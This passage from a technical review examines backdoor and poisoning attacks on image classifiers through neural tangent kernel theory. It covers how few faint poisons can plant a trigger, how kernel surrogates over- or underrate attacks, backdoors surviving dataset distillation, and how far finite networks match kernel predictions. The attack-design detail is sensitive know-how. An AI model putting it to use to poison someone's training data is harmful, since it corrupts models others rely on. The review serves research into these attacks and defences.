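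The ablation may also understate how well the infinite-width kernel can work, because it used the formula for unlimited training. NTGA's poisons for $t=\infty$ did little harm to real networks either, and its poisons for early training times were much stronger. Nobody seems to have tried the infinite-width kernel in NTBA with a finite attack time.

### What one poison does to a prediction

Kernel regression gives an exact formula for the effect of a single poison. Let $f$ be the prediction after fitting the clean images $X$, and add a poison $x_p$ with label $y_p$. Define

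$$r(x,z)=k(x,z)-k(x,X)\,K^{-1}k(X,z),$$

where $K$ is the kernel table for the clean images alone. The subtracted term is the part of the similarity between $x$ and $z$ that the clean images already account for. If $x$ is itself a clean training image, the two terms are equal and $r(x,z)=0$.

Adding a multiple of $r(x,x_p)$ to $f$ therefore leaves the predictions on all clean training images unchanged. There is one multiple that also makes the prediction on the poison equal to $y_p$. The result fits every label and is still a weighted sum of similarities to the training images, so it is the new regression solution. On a triggered test image $x_a$, the prediction changes by

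$$f_{\text{new}}(x_a)-f(x_a)=\frac{r(x_a,x_p)}{r(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

The kernel's features are the network's gradients. If $\phi_\perp(x)$ is what remains of an image's feature vector after removing everything that a linear combination of the clean images' feature vectors can reproduce, then $r(x,z)=\phi_\perp(x)\cdot\phi_\perp(z)$. A poison can therefore influence test images only through features that the clean data do not span.

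Suppose trucks have the label −1 and deer +1. The attacker labels a slightly altered truck +1, but the clean model scores it near −1, so the last factor is about 2. If the poison's remainder has length 0.5 and the test image's remainder has a component of 0.2 in the same direction, the ratio is 0.4. The test image's score rises from −1 to −0.2, and the model still classifies it as a truck. If the attacker halves the poison's remainder to 0.25, the ratio doubles to 0.8, the score becomes +0.6, and the model classifies the image as a deer.

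A fainter trigger in the training image can therefore make a stronger backdoor. The regression has to give the faint trigger a large weight to get from −1 to +1, so the full trigger has an even larger effect at test time. The optimised poisons did contain weakened stripes, and the stripes were weakest when there were fewest poisons. Hayase and Oh suggest that when there are many poisons, each test image is more likely to have a poison whose remainder points in a similar direction, so each poison can carry a stronger trigger and still work.

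*A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) uses a kernel argument to reach a similar conclusion, that efficient poisons resemble their clean originals and differ from one another. The argument assumes the network is a kernel regression, so it adds no independent evidence that real networks behave this way.

### Why the kernel overrates a few poisons

The next table compares kernel regression and the real network on new test images. Both columns for the optimised attack use the same poisons, made with the trained network's kernel.

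| Poisons | Success on the kernel (%) | Success on the network (%) | Random triggered trucks, network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 95.2 | 72.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 49.6 |

Without any poison, the network already mistook 5.5% of triggered trucks for deer. With 300 random poisons, it mistook 89.3% of them, and 30 optimised poisons were about as effective. A single optimised poison had very little effect on the network, although it was nearly enough to control the kernel.

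The gap had to narrow somewhat once the network's success began to rise, because the kernel's was already close to 100%. The one-poison formula suggests a second reason. It assumes that the victim fits the poison's label completely, but a faint poison is slow to fit. When the kernel table includes the poison, the poison's diagonal entry in the table's inverse is $1/r(x_p,x_p)$. The table's smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most $r(x_p,x_p)$, the squared length of the poison's remainder. Halving the remainder's length cuts this limit to a quarter.

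The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) uses this standard result to compare kernels. A single poison's faintness, which makes it strong after unlimited training, may therefore leave it almost unlearned when training ends. With more poisons, the triggers are stronger and the victim should learn them sooner.

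Regularisation, which penalises large weights, would have a similar effect. Suppose that no clean image varies along the direction of the trigger, the training poison has strength $z$, and the penalty has strength $c$. Ridge regression, which adds such a penalty to the squared loss, then responds to a test trigger of strength 1 with a change of

$$\frac{2z}{z^2+c}.$$

With no penalty this is $2/z$, which grows without limit as the poison gets fainter. With a penalty it is largest at $z=\sqrt c$ and falls towards zero for fainter poisons. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poison can backdoor a regularised linear classifier if it points in a direction that the clean data barely occupy. That poison has to be strong enough to overcome the regularisation, whereas NTBA's is faint.

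More copies of a poison can also overcome the penalty. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied $m$ nearly identical mislabelled poisons in kernel ridge regression and found that their effect is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{c+k_\zeta m},$$

where $k_\zeta$ is a poison's similarity to itself. With $c=0$, as in NTBA's surrogate, one poison does as much as thirty. With $c=10$ and $k_\zeta=1$, one poison has 9% of the maximum effect, three have 23%, ten have 50% and thirty have 75%. These are not predictions for the WideResNet, since Granziol's formula neglects the poisons' interaction with the clean data. But they show how a learner that resists fitting a few odd labels could start far behind NTBA's surrogate and catch up as the number of poisons grows.

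These explanations don't easily account for one result. A single poison had 0.2% success on the network for the triggered images used to optimise it, compared with 11.0% for new images. Normally, an attack should work best on the images used to design it. Hayase and Oh think a network's predictions may be harder to change near its training points, but they leave the question open.

### The Laplace kernel

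The kernel's own vulnerability to a single poison might be a property of all kernels. To find out, Hayase and Oh also attacked the Laplace kernel,

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma},$$

in which similarity decays with the distance between two images at a rate set by $\sigma$. Starting from random noise, one poison gave 100% success against the NTK on the images used in the optimisation. Ten poisons gave only 11% against the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% for both.

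They attribute the difference to the influence of distant points. With a small $\sigma$, Laplace regression approaches a nearest-neighbour rule, in which a poison affects only the images closest to it. By contrast, the NTK of a fully connected network grows with the norm of either input and stays large between distant points.

In a small example, the clean points are at $(x,1,0)$ with label +1 and at $(x,-1,0)$ with label −1, for every whole number $x$ from −100 to 100. The trigger adds 1 to the third coordinate, and the attacker adds one poison at $(0,-1,z)$ with label +1. Against the infinite-width kernel of a three-layer network, a poison with $z=0.000001$ made the trigger flip the prediction for every negative point. Against the Laplace kernel, the best choice was $z=1$, and the trigger flipped the prediction for only one point. That poison had almost no effect on points more than 10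 away from it.

This explanation works less well for images of equal length. Geifman and colleagues proved that, on a sphere, the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent the same functions as the Laplace kernel. The two kernels' eigenvalues also shrink at the same rate. The kernels differ off the sphere, but they performed almost identically on real data in Geifman and colleagues' experiments. If distance from the sphere makes the NTK easy to backdoor, scaling all images to the same length should remove much of the difference between the kernels. Hayase and Oh do not report that test. If their CIFAR-10 comparison used the trained WideResNet's kernel, as their main attack did, learned image features that the Laplace kernel lacks could also explain some of the contrast.

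A kernel that is easy to backdoor is not necessarily a good surrogate. The infinite-width kernel was easy to backdoor in both the small example and the ablation, but its poisons mostly failed on the WideResNet.

### Other triggers and architectures

NTBA's advantage depended on the trigger. With a 3×3 checkered patch at a random position, 30 optimised poisons gave 65.5% success on the WideResNet, compared with 20.6% for 30 random poisons and 73.4% for 100 random ones. NTBA therefore reduced the number of poisons needed by less than the factor of ten seen with stripes. The optimiser faded the patch in some images but left it unchanged in others, and Hayase and Oh suspect that the optimiser got stuck.

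The paper also tests NTBA on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, using two ImageNet classes (slot machines and Australian terriers). When the network was trained from scratch, one optimised poison gave 100% attack success, but one random poison gave 46%. When the network was pretrained, one poison of either kind had no effect, while three optimised poisons gave 60% and three random ones 16%. These percentages come from only 50 test images. The results show that NTBA can work on a second architecture, and that a single poison, which failed on the WideResNet, can succeed on another network. But the kernel ablation covers only the WideResNet, and the ConvNeXt experiment does not test whether poisons made with one architecture's trained kernel work on another architecture.

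Hayase and Oh spent 2 GPU-hours on the kernel table for the clean data, then 5 to 12 hours on a four-GPU machine for each optimisation. As with NTGA, the computation grows with the cube of the number of images, so scaling the comparison up from 8,000 to 40,000 would multiply it by 125.

There appears to be no published replication of the kernel ablation. Peinemann and colleagues describe NTBA as an attack from the infinite-width perspective, but NTBA uses the infinite-width kernel only for the ablation and to help explain why networks are vulnerable. The closest later evidence comes from the same group's *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), in which they planted backdoors by changing only labels, without using a kernel. They trained networks on ordinary backdoored data, recorded the weights during training, and then chose labels for clean images that would push a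 network's weights in the same direction at each recorded point.

The attack was weak when it used only randomly initialised networks and much stronger when they had been trained for one pass, as with NTBA's kernels. More training made the attack somewhat weaker, whereas NTBA kept improving. Jha and colleagues think the recorded networks drift too far from the victim's path later in training.

Their poisons also transferred between architectures. With 1,500 changed labels, an attack designed on a ResNet-32 succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 40% of the time on a large pretrained vision transformer whose owner trained only the last layer. Poisons designed with a surrogate built from trained finite networks can therefore work on other architectures. However, this attack changes far more training examples than NTBA's 10, and its results are weak evidence of how NTBA's images would transfer.

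A theoretical result suggests that kernels can also underestimate how well backdoors work. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a simple model in which the training and test triggers have the same strength. When the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong to work on a lazy learner, but only about 3.2 times as strong to work on a learner that adapts its features. This is because the poison creates a feature in the second learner that detects the trigger and responds to the square of the trigger's strength. In their experiments on image data, the trigger could also be weaker when a network was trained to learn features than when the same network was trained lazily.

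Seddik and Seddik count NTBA among the analyses of lazy learners. This fits its regression formula, but its best kernel came from a network that had already learned features. Because those features came from clean data, the surrogate cannot develop a new trigger detector while fitting the poisons, as a real victim can. The kernel could therefore underestimate an attack's chances when the trigger is strong, even though it greatly overestimated the chances of a single faint poison.

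## What happens when other training sets are optimised against a kernel

Most papers on NTGA report how a poison affects real networks, but not how it affects the kernel that produced it. Research on dataset distillation reports both effects for the training sets it optimises. It has the harmless aim of replacing a large training set with a few synthetic images that train a model nearly as well.

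Nguyen, Chen and Lee did this with a kernel in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020), and called their algorithm Kernel Inducing Points (KIP). A year later Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, extended it to convolutional kernels. Like NTGA, KIP puts a closed-form prediction in place of training and adjusts the training images by gradient steps, but it lowers the loss instead of raising it:

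$$\min_{X_S,\,Y_S}\;\tfrac12\big\|\,Y_T-k(X_T,X_S)\,(K_S+cI)^{-1}\,Y_S\big\|^2 .$$

Here $X_S$ and $Y_S$ are the synthetic images and their labels, $K_S$ is the table of kernel scores between those images, and $X_T$ and $Y_T$ are a batch of real images and their labels. The penalty $c$ is a millionth of the average diagonal entry of $K_S$, so the formula practically describes unlimited training.

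Anyone can then train an ordinary network on the same images. *Differentially Private Kernel Inducing Points using features from ScatterNets* (2023) points out that nobody has proved that images made for a kernel suit a broad class of networks. The evidence for transfer is therefore experimental.

### Two accuracies for the same images

Nguyen and colleagues used the kernel of a network with four convolutional layers and average pooling, which NTGA's surrogates lacked. On one GPU, a single step with 100 synthetic images would have taken over seven minutes, so they used hundreds of GPUs. They then trained finite networks of the same design, with 1,024 channels per layer. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the kernel's score before the network's. Whitening transforms the images linearly to even out the variance between directions, so that broad, smooth patterns no longer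 dominate.

| Images | Labels | 10 synthetic images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened | Fixed | 58.5 / 49.9 | 67.6 / 62.7 | 72.5 / 68.6 |
| Whitened | Learned | 64.7 / 47.9 | 75.6 / 58.9 | 78.4 / 66.1 |
| Not whitened | Fixed | 50.7 / 38.6 | 61.0 / 49.2 | 67.2 / 56.7 |
| Not whitened | Learned | 56.4 / 36.7 | 69.6 / 47.4 | 72.1 / 55.8 |

In the table, the network always does worse than the kernel, by 4 to 22 points. On the full set of natural images, the two nearly tie. With whitening, the kernel scored 83.2% and the network 82.1% when trained with squared loss, and without whitening they scored 76.1% and 76.9%. Most of the gap in the table therefore probably comes from optimising the images against the kernel, although the training sets also differ greatly in size.

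This is clearest when KIP adjusts the labels along with the images. The kernel's accuracy then rises in all six comparisons, and the network's falls. Nguyen and colleagues also found that running KIP longer generally improved the network's accuracy, but reduced it when the labels were learned. KIP seems to use the extra freedom to fit details that only the kernel can use. But with one whitened image per class of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, learning the labels raised the network's accuracy from 44.5% to 57.3%.

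Adjusting labels is not harmful in itself. A variant called Label Solve keeps the images natural and changes only the labels. With 500 whitened images, the kernel reached 65.9% and the network 62.0%.

Whitening with fixed labels gave the smallest gaps. It may help by making the kernel's eigenvalues more even, which would let a network get closer to the kernel's endpoint in a limited number of steps. The experiments don't test this explanation.

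As the theory predicts, the gap also shrank as the finite network grew wider, though images distilled with the kernel remained useful to networks with only 64 channels. This is a cleaner test of width than any in the NTGA literature, because it changes the width while keeping the training images fixed. But it varies the width of the network trained on the images, not the surrogate's, so it doesn't show whether an infinitely wide surrogate makes better data than a finite one.

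Images optimised for one of three convolutional kernels gave significantly lower accuracy with the other two, so changing the architecture reduced accuracy even between kernels. Choosing one of the three kernels at random at each optimisation step nearly removed that loss and also improved the accuracy of the three corresponding finite networks. Yuan and Wu computed each poison from a single kernel, but a poisoner could choose among several in the same way.

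These network scores are favourable because Nguyen and colleagues tried several learning rates, weight penalties, losses and stages of KIP's optimisation, and chose the combination that scored best on 5,000 held-out images. A poisoner can't tune the victim's training in this way. This difference may partly explain why a formula for unlimited training works here, when NTGA's poisons for $t=\infty$ did little to real networks. The images distilled with the pooling kernel rely mostly on patterns with small eigenvalues, which networks learn slowly, but a network can be trained for thousands of passes over 100 images.

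### What replaced the infinite-width kernel

Later methods have beaten these scores. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba, 2022) kept the regression formula but took the kernel from finite networks. Its method, FRePo, freezes a network's hidden layers and uses the inner product of two images' last-layer features as the kernel. It draws the network from a pool of networks with different starting weights and amounts of training. After each update of the images, it trains the chosen network on them for one step, and it replaces networks that have trained for too long.

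With 500 CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on FRePo's data reached 71.7% accuracy, and kernel regression on network features reached 74.4%. This gap is under 3 points, compared with 12 for the infinite-width kernel with whitening and learned labels, even though FRePo also learns its labels. The two papers used different architectures and training recipes, so the kernel is not the only possible cause. With 10 images, the infinite-width kernel gave the better network, at 49.9% against 46.8%. Overall, the infinite-width kernel's disadvantage is much milder here than in Hayase and Oh's backdoor experiment, where its poisons hardly beat random ones.

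FRePo also cut training time by a factor of about 100 compared with earlier methods. The survey *Data Distillation* (2023) says that FRePo scales and generalises better than KIP but needs a wide network to work well.

Most newer methods drop the regression formula. *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes three families of these methods, which match synthetic data to real data by the gradients they produce, the distribution of their features, or the path that a network's weights take during training. *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (2026) says that path matching gives the best results. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) favours matching feature distributions, which avoids nested optimisation. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (2026) warns that a kernel may miss the complex dynamics of training. Some work on kernels continues. *Generalized Kernel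 Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025), for instance, approximates a related infinite-width kernel with the outputs of many random networks.

### Datasets meant to make networks robust

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used the same machinery for a different purpose. They wanted a training set that would make any network trained on it resistant to adversarial examples, without special training. Their algorithm, adv-KIP, solves

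$$\min_{X,\,Y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(k(X_T+\delta,\,X)\,K^{-1}Y,\;Y_T\big).$$

At each step, the method perturbs a batch of real images to fool the kernel, then adjusts the training images and labels so that the kernel classifies the perturbed batch correctly. On CIFAR-10, Tsilivis and colleagues optimised 40,000 images against the kernel of a three-layer fully connected network, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They then trained several networks on the resulting dataset. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test images, under an ordinary gradient attack, and under AutoAttack, a set of four stronger attacks.

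| Model trained on the optimised images | Clean | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel itself | 60.1 | 36.3 | not reported |
| Matching network, 1,024 neurons wide | 46.3 | 39.2 | not reported |
| Small convolutional network | 72.1 | 67.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| VGG-11 | 74.9 | 53.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 81.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The paper says the matching networks do at least as well as the kernels, both on clean images and under attack. On CIFAR-10 this is true only under attack, since clean accuracy fell by 14 points. Resistance to the gradient attack carried over to the networks, and was stronger on three convolutional networks than on the kernel. This is suspicious, because an effect tuned to one model normally weakens on others.

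AutoAttack showed that the robustness was false. The networks had become so confident that the gradient attack lost its direction. For two classes, let $m$ be the margin by which the right output exceeds the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m .$$

The factor in front is about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about two billionths at a margin of 20. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant raises the margin without changing any decision, so a network can shrink this gradient without becoming harder to attack. Once rounding error outweighs the gradient, an attack that follows it makes no progress. On the small convolutional network, the part of AutoAttack that follows the cross-entropy gradient left accuracy at 66.3%. A version whose loss does not depend on the scale of the outputs reduced it to 0%,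 and an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 0.03%.

Tsilivis and colleagues found vanishing gradients in the kernel models too, so the flaw did not originate in the finite networks. The optimisation rewarded resistance to gradient attacks, which vanishing gradients easily provide, and the effect transferred to the finite networks. The flaw does not depend on the infinite-width kernel either, since an older "robust" dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues had made with an adversarially trained finite network, failed in the same way. The small convolutional network trained on that kind of data scored 52.9% under the gradient attack and 0% under AutoAttack.

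The small convolutional network showed no resistance until about 250 passes over the data, after its training loss had reached zero. A poisoning victim who stopped training earlier would have missed the effect. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because their formula describes the end of training. ResNet-20 never became resistant, and they suspect that it learns different features from those that matter to a fully connected kernel. However, NTGA's early poisons, which also came from a fully connected kernel, worked well on the related ResNet-18.

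### Backdoors in distilled data

Distilled images already look odd, so a trigger in them would be hard to notice. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023) added triggered images with the attacker's label to a clean dataset and distilled the mixture with KIP, using the kernel of a three-layer network. They measured the attack success rate on the kernel and on a ResNet trained on the distilled images, using the ResNet result as the baseline for a test of defences. The table gives these rates in per cent, with 50 synthetic images per class.

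| Trigger | CIFAR-10, kernel | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Traffic signs, kernel | Traffic signs, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 2×2 | 82.4 | 25.7 | 76.8 | 1.0 |
| White square, 4×4 | 92.9 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 1.1 |
| White square, 8×8 | 98.2 | 51.7 | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| White square, 16×16 | 99.9 | 85.7 | 98.9 | 70.1 |
| White square, 32×32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Optimised pattern over the whole image, 30% opacity | 100 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 65.3 |

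Small triggers worked on the kernel, but their effect mostly disappeared on the network, while large triggers mostly carried over. The 32×32 square's success is misleading because the square covers the whole image, which makes every triggered image the same white picture. The attack succeeds if the model gives that picture the attacker's label, so each run can only score 0% or 100%. This explains averages such as 67% over three runs in some of the paper's other tests.

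Chung and colleagues derived a more serious attack, the faint optimised pattern, from the kernel formula. They chose a pattern that the kernel could fit alongside the clean labels and that a small synthetic set could reproduce. On the kernel, it beat a plain white veil of the same opacity by 24 points on CIFAR-10. They don't report how the veil did on the ResNet after distillation, so we don't know how much designing the pattern with the kernel helps against real networks. Without distillation, the pattern beat the veil by only 4.3 points on a small convolutional network (99.8% against 95.5%).

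Whole-image triggers also survived distillation by FRePo and by distribution matching, with success rates between 76% and 83%. Evidently, a large enough pattern can get into distilled data without the infinite-width kernel. *Dark Distillation* (2025) later planted backdoors in datasets that someone else had already distilled, without access to the original images, and reports that the backdoors worked across distillation methods and architectures.

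Chung and colleagues report a separate test of transfer between architectures, but some of their numbers can't be right. They list 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network trained on 500 distilled images, whereas a network of that kind reached only 70% when trained on the full dataset.

### How much of the effect reaches a network

In the traffic-sign results with the 4×4 trigger, clean accuracy was 70.9% on the kernel and 73.3% on the ResNet, so the ordinary task carried over completely. The success rate of the backdoor in the same images fell from 81.9% on the kernel to 1.1% on the ResNet. A poor match between kernel and network would not by itself explain why the ordinary task carried over and the backdoor did not.

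In ordinary distillation, the share of the kernel's accuracy above guessing that a network keeps can vary widely. With whitening and fixed labels, the network kept 82% on CIFAR-10 with 10 images and 94% with 500. With learned labels and no whitening, it kept 63% with 100 images. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the network kept less than half at best with one image per class.

Broad effects, such as the general look of a class or a pattern across the whole picture, carried over best. Small triggers and jointly learned labels lost more of their effect because they depended on finer details of the kernel. NTGA's early poisons should therefore transfer more easily than NTBA's faint triggers.

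The backdoor comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finite width, because the ResNet differed from the surrogate in both architecture and width. Small triggers may have failed because a convolutional network treats a patch of pixels differently from the surrogate. Training fully connected networks of increasing width on the same distilled images would separate the two effects. If the 4×4 trigger began to work as the networks grew wider, its failure would be due to finite width.

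## How closely finite networks follow infinite-width theory

A poison that works on the kernel may fail on a network because of the network's finite width, its architecture or the way its owner trained it. Experiments on clean data separate these causes better, because they compare a network with the kernel of the same architecture. In these experiments, ordinary networks depart substantially from the kernel description, and the kernel changes fastest in the first few passes over the data. Many of the basic measurements date from 2020. Later work examines how wide a network must be for the departure to end, and whether infinite width has to mean lazy training.

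### Accuracy at finite and infinite width

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and differed only near the output, where one flattened its last feature maps into a vector and the other used global average pooling. To stay close to the theory, they trained the baseline networks with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. The table compares the networks' test accuracy, in per cent, with that of the matching infinite-width kernels. The last column is for a simpler kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer is trained.

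| Architecture | Finite network | Neural tangent kernel | Last-layer kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.82 | 58.05 | 58.61 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.68 | 66.64 | 66.69 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.26 | 76.97 | 78.0 |

The NTK scored about 10 points higher than the first two networks and about 3 points lower than the pooled one. The comparison slightly favours the kernels, because Lee and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty for each kernel and left the baseline networks unregularised. Much of the fully connected network's deficit came from its random initialisation. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks closed the gap with the kernel, which already describes an average over initialisations.

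Infinite width alone does not hurt performance, but infinite-width kernels do worse than finite networks that combine convolution with pooling, as most modern image classifiers do. Averaging several of these networks widened their lead.

Shifting an image also shifts a convolutional layer's output, but this property has no effect on the predictions of a flattened convolutional network, which has no pooling, in the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues found that a wide finite network behaved similarly, losing accuracy on shifted test images as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network with weight decay kept much more of its accuracy. This supports Yuan and Wu's explanation of why their two surrogates produced similar-looking poisons, since their convolutional surrogate had no pooling either.

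An attacker could add pooling, but it would require a lot of computation. Computing the pooled kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 GPU-hours, and an attacker would have to recompute the training images' scores at every step of gradient ascent. Splitting the data into blocks would reduce the computation and help with rounding error, which in 32-bit arithmetic was larger than the pooled kernel's smallest eigenvalues at around 10,000 images.

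The last-layer kernel did at least as well as the NTK in every row and needs about half the memory and computation. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the NTK correctly describes how hidden layers train, because a kernel that leaves those layers untrained is just as accurate.

### Learning rates and weight decay

A large learning rate is one of two ordinary training choices that break the match between a network and its kernel, even when the network is wide. A network can still train at rates somewhat above the threshold where its linear expansion becomes unstable, because it can move to a region where the loss curves less. This move changes its kernel, so the original expansion no longer describes the network. In the 2020 experiments, larger learning rates added one or two points to the accuracy of the fully connected and pooled networks. They added about five points to the flattened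 network under the usual weight scaling, but had little effect under the scaling used in NTK theory.

The second is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the kernel pulls them towards their starting values. This matters because the kernel is computed from the starting weights, which weight decay gradually erases. Combined with early stopping, weight decay raised the flattened network's accuracy by 10 to 15 points, making it more accurate than both kernels.

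Early stopping is closely related to the ridge penalty. After training time $t$, a wide network has learned a share $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Ridge regression with penalty $c$ learns a share $\lambda/(\lambda+c)$. If $c=1/(\eta t)$, the shares are 63% and 50% for a pattern with $\lambda=c$, and 9.5% and 9.1% for one with $\lambda=c/10$. Lee and colleagues confirmed on image data that the two methods behave alike. An attacker using NTGA could therefore probably replace the attack time with a ridge penalty and avoid computing the matrix exponential.

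### Standard networks and their linear versions

Another way to test the theory is to train a finite network's linear expansion around its random starting weights and compare it with the trained network itself. The expansion is lazy by construction, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the network gains by leaving the lazy regime. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) made this comparison in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, using the small LeNet and the much larger AlexNet. They used squared loss with the usual momentum and weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet task was to tell ten kinds of snake apart.

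| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Linear expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times as wide | ImageNet snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

At standard width, the linear version of LeNet did about as well on MNIST as logistic regression on the raw pixels. Widening the network nearly closed the gap between LeNet and its linear version on MNIST but left a 13-point gap on CIFAR-10. Samarin and colleagues also tracked the outputs of the network and its linear version for individual MNIST digits during training. The outputs diverged immediately at standard width but stayed closer as the width grew.

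The gaps reflect both feature learning and the linear models' difficulty fitting the training data. LeNet has about 60,000 weights, and fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images means matching 500,000 numbers. A linear model with 60,000 coefficients can't do that in general, and on CIFAR-10 the linear LeNet fitted only 42.9% of its training images. Widening the network adds coefficients, but many of the features remain nearly redundant, so the data remain hard to fit by gradient descent. Each result comes from a single run, although the larger gaps are too wide to be explained by chance.

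The most relevant comparison for NTGA comes from Chizat and colleagues' earlier work on lazy training, which Samarin and colleagues list beside their own. A widened ResNet-18 reached 91.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training, but only 56.7% when scaling its output forced it into the lazy regime. The kernel description must therefore miss much of what an ordinary ResNet-18 learns, yet NTGA worked well on ordinary networks of this design.

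### How the kernel changes during training

Accuracy shows that networks leave the lazy regime, but not when. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical kernel of a ResNet-20 through 200 passes over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the tables of kernel scores at two moments, they measured the distance between them as

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_1^2)\,\operatorname{Tr}(K_2^2)}}.$$

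This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the tables, so a kernel that only grows or shrinks overall counts as unchanged.

The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three passes, then kept changing at a much lower, roughly constant speed. Standard training lowers the learning rate in stages, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, so Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate and saw the same pattern. They found similar results for a wide residual network and a simple convolutional one.

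They also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently shuffled data. When the copies were made after the first few passes through the data, networks on a straight line between their final weights also had low error, which was not the case for copies made earlier. The fast phase therefore determines much about the kind of solution the network will reach.

To find out when the kernel becomes useful, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear expansion at that point, and continued training the expansion. When they switched after three or four passes, the final error was at most a third of the error from expanding at initialisation. When they switched after 30 to 90 passes, it matched that of the fully trained network. The kernel accounts for only part of the early gain, because the expansion also starts from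 the network's predictions at the switch. But the timing agrees with Hayase and Oh's backdoor experiment, in which a kernel taken after one pass already made far better poisons than one taken before training.

Even when trained at the lowest practical learning rate after the switch, the network outperformed its linear expansion if the switch came within the first few passes through the training data, so finite width alone was enough to make the fixed kernel inaccurate.

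Whether such changes alter a poison's effect depends on the attack time. In the earlier example with two poisoned training images, raising their similarity to each other from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the fully trained prediction from −0.25 to −1, even though the two kernel tables are only about 0.02 apart by the measure above. The same change would barely affect the prediction very early in training.

A poison aimed at a small $t$ therefore tolerates this kind of kernel error much better than one aimed at $t=\infty$. It is still vulnerable to shifts in the similarities between validation and training images, which also change fastest at the start of training. But the poison works as long as the prediction has the wrong sign, and broad patterns in the images probably keep their sign under many different kernels.

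### How wide is wide enough?

The original theorems describe what happens as the width goes to infinity, which leaves open how wide a network has to be. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a version with explicit numbers and checked every step of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. It covers a network with one hidden layer of $p$ neurons, an output divided by $\sqrt p$, and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh. The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero. Let $r(t)$ be the errors on the training points, $y$ the labels and $\lambda_0$ a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel table. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability

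$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2\,e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$$

at every time $t$.

The proof has to avoid circular reasoning. The errors shrink at this rate only if the kernel stays close to its initial value, which requires the neurons to barely move, which in turn requires the errors to shrink. Zhu considers the first moment at which any neuron could have moved too far, and shows that no such moment occurs in a wide enough network.

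For 16 random points in eight dimensions and a 99% chance of success, the required width is about $2.5\times10^{15}$ to $5.4\times10^{15}$ neurons. Zhu calculated these figures numerically from the theorem's conditions, outside Lean. Each neuron has nine trainable weights, so the network would have more than 20 quadrillion weights to fit 16 labels. The required width grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of points divided by $\lambda_0$. If $\lambda_0$ stayed the same, one of NTGA's blocks of 4,000 images would need around $10^{25}$ neurons.

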